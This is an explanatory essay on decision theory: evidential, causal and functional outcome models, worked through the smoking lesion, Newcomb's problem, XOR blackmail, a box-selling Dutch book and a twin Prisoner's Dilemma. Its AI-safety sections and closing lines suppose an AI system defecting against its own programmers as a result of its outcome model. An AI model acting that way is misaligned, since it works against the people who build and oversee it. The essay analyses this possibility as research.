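# Decision Theory and the Question "What Happens If the AI Takes This Action?"

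## The function that predicts what each action would bring about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Nearly all versions of the theory share the rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility. They differ on one part of that rule, the function that gives, for each action, the probability of every outcome if the agent were to take it. Philosophers have argued about this function since the late 1960s. Soares and Fallenstein extended the argument to artificial intelligence in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). A machine that chooses by expected utility also needs such a function, and they held that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of it.

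In symbols the rule is to pick the action a with the largest value of

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The utility function U(o) assigns a number to how much the agent values outcome o. P_a(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does a. The utility function only ranks outcomes, so two chess programs that both aim at checkmate can still differ in which move they predict will lead to it. Those predictions belong to P_a, the agent's outcome model. For an AI system, P_a is the function that predicts what happens if the AI takes a given action.

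The subscript matters because the chance of an outcome can depend on the action. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to use the same chance of passing for both actions. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns numbers to her case. Passing after a dull week of study is worth 1 to her and failing after one is worth −8, while passing after a week of fun is worth 5 and failing after one is worth −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.1, and that of not studying is −0.6.

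Every serious theory agrees about the student, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. The theories disagree when an action is a sign of an outcome but not a cause of it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writes the rule in the form above and defines the probability function only by its role in the formula. He observes that decision theorists disagree about which function plays that role. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, treats a large family of theories the same way and credits the idea to James Joyce, whose 1999 book presented the two main rivals as special cases of one formula. Elga places only a weak formal requirement on P_a, which is that the probability of a must be 1 on the supposition that the agent does a. Two agents with the same goals and evidence can therefore choose differently.

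### Three ways to suppose an action

Ordinary English has two kinds of "if". Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from an online reference site, illustrates them with the Kennedy assassination. Almost anybody will accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did", since somebody certainly shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim, because it requires a second gunman ready to shoot. In the first sentence, the listener treats Oswald's innocence as new information and fits it to everything else she knows, including Kennedy's death. In the second, she imagines the moment before the shot, changes Oswald's decision and nothing earlier, and works out what would happen next.

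The first kind of supposition, applied to one's own actions, is conditioning. It sets P_a(o) equal to P(o | a), the probability that o and a both hold divided by the probability of a. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses this outcome model, so an agent who follows EDT picks the action she would be most pleased to learn she had taken.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second kind, intervention, which sets P_a(o) equal to P(o | do(a)). The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who formalized the idea with causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and for each node a table of its probabilities given its direct causes, called its parents. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* borrows one of Pearl's graphs, in which arrows run from the season to rain and to a garden sprinkler,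 from both of those to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. Somebody who finds the sprinkler running learns something about the season, but somebody who switches it on wets the pavement without learning anything about the season.

The probability of any complete state of the graph is the product of one factor per node, each of the form P(node | its parents). Computing the effect of do(a) means deleting the factor for the action node, fixing that node at a, and leaving every other factor unchanged. Deleting the factor amounts to cutting the arrows that lead into the action, so an intervention can change the probabilities only of things downstream of the action.

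The third candidate intervenes further back in the graph. It treats the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function F, sets the output of F to a, and lets everything that depends on that output change accordingly: P_a(o) = P(o | do(F = a)). Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known theory of this type. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* explains the choice as one of which node the agent sets: its action, the physical circuitry that produces the action, or the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs. Setting the circuitry also changes what somebody who scans it will believe. Setting the algorithm's output changes that too, along with the behaviour of a distant machine that runs the same algorithm but has never had any contact with the agent.

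Pearl's rules do not settle how to draw a graph that includes a mathematical fact as a node, and Arbital acknowledges that no general method exists. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if a fixed function gave an output it does not actually give, and there is no agreed account of what makes such a statement true. This is a disadvantage of the third model compared with the other two, although the causal model also needs someone to supply the right graph.

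### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies promoted the false idea that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. Philosophers assume a version of this idea is true in the smoking lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits to Brian Skyrms. In this problem, a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.

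In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of those 200, 160 smoke (80%), and of the other 800, 160 smoke (20%). Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, as do 5% of the people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking adds 10 to a person's utility, and cancer subtracts 100. An agent who knows all this, but not whether she has the lesion, is deciding whether to smoke.

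With the lesion, her expected utility is 10 − 50 = −40 if she smokes and −50 if she abstains. Without it, she can expect 10 − 5 = 5 if she smokes and −5 if she abstains. The outcome models share these four numbers but differ in the probability they assign to her having the lesion.

Under conditioning, the weight depends on the action. Half of the 320 smokers have the lesion, so smoking comes to 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 5 = −17.5. Only 40 of the 680 abstainers (about 5.9%) have it, so abstaining comes to about −7.6, and the agent abstains because this is the higher value.

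The weight on the lesion stays at 20% under intervention because the calculation cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Smoking comes to 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 5 = −4, and abstaining comes to 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−5) = −14, so the agent smokes. The ranking has reversed even though her values and information are the same.

Most decision theorists think that intervention gives the right answer in this case. Smoking leaves the agent 10 better off whether or not she has the lesion, and nothing she does now will change whether she has it. David Lewis called the evidential agent's conduct "managing the news". She gives up a pleasure to get better evidence about her health, but this doesn't change her health.

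The evidential side has two replies. The first is that the −4 that intervention assigns to smoking doesn't predict how smokers fare, since people in this population who smoke average −17.5. Arbital notes the same oddity in a parallel case about cats and a parasite, where the causal calculation picks the right action but gives the wrong figure for it. An agent that smoked and then used its pre-decision figures to decide how much to pay for health insurance would offer too little.

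The other reply is the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. The lesion must influence the choice through something, presumably a craving, and an agent can notice a craving before she acts on it. Suppose that 80% of people with the lesion feel the craving and 20% of the others do, and that our agent feels it. Before she decides, she already puts her chance of having the lesion at 50% and her chance of cancer at 27.5%, and smoking gives her no further evidence about either. Conditioning now gives −17.5 for smoking and −27.5 for abstaining, so she smokes. The defence seems to me to work where it applies, but it requires the agent to have good access to her own inclinations, which a computer program may not have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it rescues EDT here but argue that it fails in other cases.

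### Predictors and policies

The lesion is a physical cause. The problem changes when the correlation comes from a predictor, meaning another party or a program that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. The original example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a 99% accuracy record has already forecast the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

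Conditioning gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Intervention holds the contents fixed. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the agent takes both whatever q is. In the third model, a different output from the decision procedure would also mean a different forecast, because the predictor bases it on a model of that same procedure. The expected payoffs are then the same as under conditioning.

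Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for FDT on this difference between a predictor and a lesion. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. Neither causes the other's answer, but if both are working, nobody can coherently suppose that their answers differ. A lesion computes nothing about the agent's choice, so for an FDT agent the chance of cancer is the same whether she smokes or not.

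| Outcome model | Smoke | Abstain | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | −17.5 | −7.6 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervention on the action (CDT) | −4 | −14 | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| Supposing the procedure's output (FDT) | −4 | −14 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Causal decision theorists deny that the second pair of columns counts against them. They say that the million is either there or not, and that a friend who could see inside the box would advise taking both in either case. In their view, people who take one box end up richer because the predictor offered them better options, and rewarding an irrational choice does not make it rational. Their opponents answer that the predictor rewards taking one box, whatever the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the reward. The dispute remains unsettled after fifty years. With these prizes, conditioning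 favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so she needs to do only slightly better than chance.

A predictor may also forecast what the agent would do in a situation that has not come up yet. This forecast is about part of the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, paying cannot cause his rescue, and because he already knows he is safe, refusing would not be evidence that he was left behind. Causal and evidential reasoners therefore both refuse to pay, so a driver who predicts this leaves them in the desert. Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates whole policies from the agent's standpoint before any observation. From that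 standpoint, "pay on arrival" is better than "refuse on arrival" by the value of his life minus $1,000.

### How the dispute arose

The first approach was to condition on the act. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory weights each payoff by the agent's degree of belief in getting it, conditional on performing the act. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and presented it as a conflict between expected utility and the principle of dominance, which says an agent should prefer an action that does better in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the solution to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". Because the forecast has already been made,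 the probability that it would have been "one box" is the same for both actions, and expected utility then agrees with dominance.

Gibbard and Harper worked this out in full in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). They separated an act's value as news from its effectiveness in getting the agent what she wants. Skyrms and Lewis soon found formulations that avoid probabilities of conditionals. Lewis's version lists the ways K that the things an agent cares about might depend on her acts, and averages over them: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A). The intervention sum for the smoking lesion has this form, with "lesion" and "no lesion" as the two values of K.

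In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that all these authors, despite their different notation, were reasoning about what would happen if the agent acted. Gallow quotes Joyce, who wrote that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done". Pearl's graphs later provided a mechanical way to compute the answer.

Causal decision theory became the academic standard, but EDT still has able defenders, above all the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Arbital's description of the conditional formula as "almost universally agreed to be wrong" therefore overstates the consensus. One advantage of EDT is that everybody understands conditional probability, while there is no agreed definition of causation.

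Causal theorists have a difficulty of their own, which Elga turned into a short proof. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that an agent thinks more likely true than false. In the first of his two problems, she can raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D. She cares only about being right, so she should obviously raise it. In the second, let H be the proposition that D and the state of the world in 1900 together entail that she raises her hand now. She gains a great deal if H is true and a little if she keeps her hand down. She cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so by the reasoning that favours taking both boxes, she should keep her hand down.

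No outcome model can give both verdicts. The second verdict holds for every size of fortune only if H is at least as probable on the supposition "hand down" as on "hand up". If her hand is up and D is true, H follows, so P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H). If her hand is down, H can hold only where D is false, so P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D). Together, these inequalities give P_up(D) ≤ P_down(not D), so endorsing D is no better a bet than denying it, which contradicts the first verdict. Kment proposes mixing two models, with conditioning weighted by your confidence that facts beyond your influence determine your action, and the causal model weighted by your confidence that they do not. A deterministic program faces a similar problem when it reasons about actions that its own code rules out.

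### The lesion as a set of equations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that the field lacks a common modelling language and that its authors often declare one theory better than another without defining "better". He borrows his language from medical statistics. The smoking lesion becomes four structural equations:

G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

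Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

G is the lesion, A smoking, Y cancer and U utility. Each ε stands for all the unlisted factors that affect its variable, and the sign := means that causation runs from right to left. Sjölander lets smoking cause cancer for some people, whereas in the standard story f_Y does not depend on A. Each set of values for the ε terms represents one agent, and the distribution of those values represents the population. An intervention removes the second equation and replaces A with the chosen action a in the others. The resulting utility is U(a). An EDT agent picks the a that maximises E(U | A = a; m) and a CDT agent picks the a that maximises E(U(a); m), where m is the agent's model of the world, which may be mistaken.

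This set-up bears on the tickle defence. For a single, fully specified agent, the two quantities are equal, because her utility from an action is the same whether she chose it or somebody made her do it. Conditioning and intervention differ only when an agent reasons about herself as a random member of a population. Sjölander also points out that if everybody followed EDT or CDT, the lesion would have no influence on who smokes. The correlation worries the evidential agent only if other people decide in some other way and she believes that she is like them.

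He judges a decision theory by the average utility a population would get if a policy-maker gave everyone that theory. In the numerical example, CDT agents would all smoke and average −4, while EDT agents would all abstain and average −14. He proves that CDT never does worse than EDT on this measure if the agents' models are correct and the decision theory affects utility only through the action. Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a "both boxes" forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the increase must be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

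This measure is not neutral between decision theories. It depends on what would happen if somebody set the population's decision theory, which is an intervention on the theory rather than on an action, and a committed evidentialist could object to that. But it seems the natural measure for a designer who really does set the decision procedure of many copies of a program.

### A correct goal with a wrong outcome model

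The concern for AI safety follows from the table of results, where the agents behave differently even though every row uses the same utilities. A designer could give an AI system exactly the goal she intended and still get conduct she would reject, because the system misjudges what its actions would lead to. More data would not necessarily help, because both reasoners in the lesion case already know every statistic about the population and the whole causal story. Soares and Fallenstein remark that the problems of decision theory arise whatever form an agent's preferences take, so writing the goal differently would not help either. They also argue that testing cannot replace theory, since a very capable system may meet situations its programmers never imagined.

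How much this matters depends on how often the three models lead to different choices. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that all three lead to the same choice when an action is correlated only with its effects. Many everyday decisions are of this kind, like the student's exam. AI systems may face exceptions more often than people do, because others can read their code, copy them and run them in advance. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can forecast with 90% accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them, which is enough to make the system's choice resemble Newcomb's problem.

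Designers don't always choose the outcome model deliberately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical framework from a team led by Google researchers, describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Meulemans and colleagues note that foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI agents, also predict actions and observations jointly. An agent that plans with such predictions treats its own choice as evidence about the world, and so reasons as EDT prescribes. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets similar agents cooperate without communicating, although Soares and Fallenstein had considered it a weakness that a clever opponent could exploit to make money.

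## Two offers that make an agent lose money by misjudging its own action

In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market faces an opponent who contacts it by letter. The system has heard a rumour about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and it gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The opponent is a researcher with a reputation for strict honesty who has the system's source code and can predict its reactions perfectly. She also uses information the system lacks to find out whether the scandal is real.

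She then drafts a letter that asks for $100 million and explains her rule for sending it. She sends the letter if there is no scandal and she predicts that the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that the system will refuse. Otherwise she sends nothing. Many authors call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail", and the researcher makes no threat, since nothing she does will cause the scandal.

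| | A system that would pay | A system that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal (99.6%) | Letter arrives, loses $100 million | No letter, loses nothing |
| Scandal (0.4%) | No letter, loses $150 million | Letter arrives, loses $150 million |

Suppose the letter arrives and the system reasons by conditioning. The arrival rules out the two cells without a letter. If the system then supposes that it pays, only the top left cell remains, and it loses $100 million. If it supposes that it refuses, only the bottom right cell remains, and it loses $150 million. Paying is the better news, so it pays. In this calculation, the probability of a scandal is 0 if the system pays and 1 if it refuses, even though whether a scandal happened was settled before the researcher wrote the letter.

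Based on the columns, a system that pays loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Both suffer the scandal once in 250 cases, so the $99.6 million difference is entirely money paid to the researcher. Being a system that pays doesn't bring reassurance either, because if such a system receives no letter, there is a scandal.

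A causal agent refuses to pay. Let s be its probability of a scandal once the letter has arrived. Intervention holds s fixed, so paying costs $100 million plus $150 million × s, while refusing costs only $150 million × s. Refusing is therefore better whatever s is. An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a version with a rumour of termites, in which a different output from the agent's procedure would change whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. They also point out that the causal agent believes it would have received the same letter and had the same termites if it had paid, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The agent's error does no harm here, but it loses the agent money in the box sale described below.

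### Whether self-knowledge would stop the payment

Ellery Eells's tickle defence protects EDT from the smoking lesion objection by assuming that the agent notices her craving before she acts. Khan (2023) sets out the general version in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be a common cause of an act A and a state of the world S, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, called a metatickle. Eells assumes that C can influence the act only through those beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C). An agent who knows T therefore regards A and C as independent, so her act gives her no evidence about C or S. She can then choose whatever is better in every state. But by the same argument, an evidential agent with full self-knowledge takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and gives up the million that many people count as EDT's main attraction.

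Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the tickle defence as conditioning on a confounder, a variable that influences both the act and the outcome. Evidential blackmail has no such confounder. Before any letter arrives, the truth of the rumour and the system's willingness to pay are unrelated. They become correlated among recipients only because the researcher writes only in certain cases. Similarly, if a college admits anyone who is either a good scholar or a good athlete, the athletes among its students will tend to be weaker scholars, even if the two talents are unrelated in the population.

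Soares and Fallenstein designed the problem so that Eells's argument would not apply, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. The letter is certain to be true, and a true letter and a refusal together entail a scandal. The probability of a scandal given a refusal is therefore 1, and nothing the agent learns about its own desires can lower it. The agent stops paying only if it is already certain that it won't pay, because it then cannot condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, reply that a theory that has to be given the right answer in advance can hardly be the correct theory of rational choice.

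The escape depends on exactly what the researcher predicts. Suppose she could read only the system's inclination, and the system could still act against it. A system that knew it was inclined to pay would infer from the letter that there was no scandal, and could then refuse and lose nothing. Eells's defence would then work. It fails in the original problem because Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that the forecast matches the act itself.

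### Managing the news, and Ahmed's defence

David Lewis criticized EDT for recommending that agents manage the news and wrote, with Newcomb's problem in mind, that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for it, since FDT also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. They think evidential blackmail is better evidence, and they offer a case of their own that needs no outside predictor.

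A prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads or torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a lamp flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the lamp flash red in any later round, however the coin landed. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, and he is certain that he makes the same choice each time he sees red.

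Paying does not affect the coin. But if he is someone who pays, the red flash he sees may be one he rigged himself, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In a version that Isaacs and Levinstein work out in full, he should put the chance of torture at 90% if he refuses and at about 86.7% if he pays. EDT therefore recommends paying. A craving can't explain away the correlation, because the correlation depends on what he actually chooses.

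The fullest defence of EDT is Ahmed's book *Evidence, decision and causality* (2014), which argues that agents should judge an option by how strongly it indicates good outcomes, whether or not it causes them. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would reserve the ostrich charge for theories that recommend tampering with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. They accept that EDT does not recommend such a pill, but reply that paying to rig the lamp is a mistake, whatever one calls it.

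Ahmed and Huw Price have also defended EDT by its results: people who take one box end up richer on average, and everybody can see in advance that they will. Applied to evidential blackmail, this test gives two answers. Among systems that receive the letter, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million, so paying looks better. Among all the systems the researcher investigates, payers lose $100.2 million on average and refusers lose $0.6 million. An evidentialist can say that she has the letter, so only other recipients are relevant to her. However, 249 of every 250 payers receive the letter, while only the one refuser in 250 who has the scandal does, so the comparison among recipients is between ordinary payers and the unluckiest refusers.

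An evidential agent would also use the larger group if it chose before the letter arrived. It would expect to lose $100.2 million if it is a system that would pay, and $0.6 million if it is one that would refuse. It would therefore choose to refuse, and would pay up to $99.6 million for a way to commit itself to refusing. The prisoner would also decide against paying if he chose before seeing any light, because his chance of torture is then 50% either way. The mistake may therefore be in when the agent conditions, and an evidentialist who picks her policy in advance can keep using conditional probability and still refuse.

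Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, list XOR blackmail among the cases in which EDT's advice changes over time. They don't regard every such change as a serious objection to EDT, because the agent's evidence may have changed in between. But in XOR blackmail, following the latest evidence costs the agent $99.6 million on average.

### A sale that looks profitable to a causal agent

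Oesterheld and Conitzer devised their own exploit against CDT. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 into each box she expected him to leave. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be correct, and the buyer cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed and asks how likely each box is to hold money. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 holds $3 if she predicted B2 or no purchase, so its probability of being full is p2 + p0. The probability for B2 is p1 + p0. Since p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The buyer therefore expects that box to contain at least $1.50 on average. It costs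 $1, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents and buys it.

The seller has probably predicted which box the buyer takes, so that box is empty with 75% probability. It contains 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential buyer conditions on the purchase, so he works out the 75 cents before paying and keeps his dollar. The causal buyer arrives at the same value only after he has paid and seen which box he took, and he then wishes he had taken the other one.

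| Outcome model | Response to the letter | Average result | Response to the boxes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | Pays | −$100.2 million | Buys nothing | $0 |
| Intervention on the action (CDT) | Refuses | −$0.6 million | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| Supposing the procedure's output (FDT) | Refuses | −$0.6 million | Buys nothing | $0 |

Adding an earlier offer makes the loss certain instead of average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. He treats his Tuesday choice as one more fact about the world to forecast, and he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He therefore pays the 20 cents, even though he could refuse on both days and lose nothing. A set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss is called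 a Dutch book. Abram Demski, who made a similar argument on the Alignment Forum, noted that EDT's advice also shifts over time but that only CDT is vulnerable to this kind of Dutch book. He was unsure how much weight such arguments deserve.

### The causal theorists' replies

Causal theorists can give the same reply they give to Newcomb's problem, which Wolfgang Schwarz repeats in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that an agent who ends up poorer need not have chosen badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their sale to avoid this reply by letting the buyer decline and keep his money. Causal theorists can still answer that a buyer who declines, as the seller predicted, misses a certain profit of $2, because she puts $3 in each box when she expects no purchase. This is true, but a causal buyer usually doesn't get the $2 either, because the seller tends to foresee that he will buy.

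A more constructive reply is that the buyer decided too soon. Causal theorists developed this reply for Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper in which Death has predicted which city a traveller will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), she values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If she is 90% sure that she will stay in Damascus, CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But because fleeing now looks better, she should become more confident that she will flee, and so that Death is in Aleppo. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, who build on a model of deliberation by Brian Skyrms, hold that she should keep revising her beliefs until they settle. They settle when she gives staying a probability of 50.05%, which makes both options worth $499.50.

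This procedure doesn't stop the box buyer from losing money. His beliefs settle once he thinks he is equally likely to take either box. He then no longer prefers one box to the other, but he gives each an even chance of holding $3, so buying still looks 50 cents better than declining. If the seller can predict how he breaks the tie, the buyer loses as before.

The traveller has a similar problem. Ahmed imagines that she can pay a small fee to decide by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. The blog post *Dicing with death* explains that the coin would cut her chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2, yet under CDT it seems she shouldn't pay for it. An undecided causal agent already thinks she has an even chance of surviving in either city, so the coin appears to add nothing. In both problems the agent knows that the predictor is good, but her outcome model doesn't include that knowledge when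 she evaluates her current choice.

Huttegger has modelled an evidential agent that also deliberates. Its growing self-knowledge gradually removes the correlation between its act and the prediction, and in Newcomb's problem it ends up taking both boxes, as CDT prescribes. Khan shows that evidential deliberation and CDT can still disagree in Death in Damascus. She sets the value of survival at 10 and the cost of fleeing at 1, and considers an agent that initially thinks Death is 99% reliable. If the agent's two conditional probabilities move towards each other at the same rate, it ends up certain to stay. Joyce's causal agent flees with probability 0.474.

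Other causal theorists add a test called ratifiability, which Richard Jeffrey had introduced to repair EDT. An option is ratifiable if it looks best to an agent who is sure that she will choose it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem, but the box sale has no ratifiable option. A buyer who is sure she will take B1 prefers B2, one who is sure she will take B2 prefers B1, and one who is sure she will decline expects $3 in each box and wants to buy.

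If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, tossing it to pick a box is ratifiable and earns him 50 cents on average. But the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, and then once again no option is ratifiable. She could also watch him and empty the boxes if he takes out a coin. An ordinary causal buyer would then see that tossing the coin causes him to lose money, and would go back to choosing a box without it.

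I think the most promising reply is to question whether the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. The proof that one box must look attractive assumes that he does, and Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that this may be unrealistic. Suppose he considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is, and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. He then declines both boxes. He still takes both in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is better by $1,000 on every set. This keeps the principle causal theorists care about most, that an agent should prefer an act that is better in every state. However, the agent no longer has one outcome model, and so no longer maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense.

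### How well the adversary must predict

An adversary who knew that a system reasoned by conditioning could ask for any sum below the loss at stake, and could write again whenever there was a new rumour. She would need to know something the system does not, and the system would have to trust her honesty. The box seller needs no private information. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a variant in which an outside predictor fills the boxes and the seller never looks inside. The buyer must still believe that the predictions are as accurate as the seller says.

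The $100 million letter also requires nearly perfect prediction. Suppose that the researcher is right 99% of the time, whatever the system would do and whether or not there is a scandal. Scandals are so rare that most of the letters she sends to refusers are mistakes, and a refuser who receives one should put the chance of a scandal at only 28%. Refusing therefore costs an expected $43 million, which is less than the $100 million demanded, so even an evidential agent refuses. The agent pays only if her accuracy exceeds about 99.8%. If she asked for just $150,000, a thousandth of the feared loss, an accuracy of a little over 53% would be enough to make it pay.

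A causal buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so the seller could predict his choice with 50% accuracy by guessing. She can succeed with any accuracy above that if she adjusts the amount of money. At 51% accuracy, she could put in $2.02 instead of $3. One box would still look worth at least $1.01 to the buyer, and he would lose about a cent per purchase on average.

People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program is far more exposed, because a seller who can run a copy of it on the same inputs never mispredicts its choice and keeps the whole dollar every time. Keeping the code secret would make prediction harder, but an adversary who needs to be right only 51% or 53% of the time might learn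 enough from the system's past choices.

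## A choice against an identical copy

The best predictor of a deterministic program is a second copy of it running on the same input. Suppose two such copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, each choosing to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each copy cares only about its own payoff and knows its opponent is identical. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use this game to argue that causal decision theory does not reliably find an agent's best action.

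The causal graph has three nodes: the agent's action, the copy's action and the agent's payoff. An arrow runs from each action to the payoff. No arrow connects the two actions, because the programs run separately, so intervening on the agent's action leaves the copy's action as it was. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, the causal values are

cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1.

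Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each. They would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

Two of the four combinations of actions in this calculation cannot occur, because identical deterministic programs give identical outputs. If the agent is sure that its copy will cooperate, it expects 3 from defecting, but it would get 3 only if it defected while the copy cooperated. If it is sure that the copy will defect, it expects 0 from cooperating, which would require it to cooperate while the copy defected. When these two combinations are excluded, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

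A causal agent would not learn of the mistake from experience. If it understands its own reasoning, it expects its copy to defect, so it predicts a payoff of 1 for defecting and receives 1. It wrongly predicts a payoff of 0 for cooperating, but it never cooperates, so it never sees that prediction fail.

Causal theorists can reply that their supposition is unusual but coherent. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which Kment summarises, supposing a different act in a deterministic world means supposing that a small miracle happens shortly before the act and that the earlier past stays the same. A miracle in one machine would change that machine's output but not the other's. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether an agent should base its choice on such a world when it is certain that no miracle will happen.

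### Copies that match most of the time

Perfect copies are not essential to the problem. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Let r be the probability that the two choices match. Conditioning then gives

cooperate: r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r

defect: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r.

Cooperating is better when r is above 0.75.

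| Chance that the choices match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The causal agent defects in every row. The 90% row applies to programmers who can predict with that accuracy whether their AI system will cooperate with them. If their payoffs are structured like this game's, a system that reasons by intervention will defect against its programmers, while one that reasons by conditioning will cooperate.

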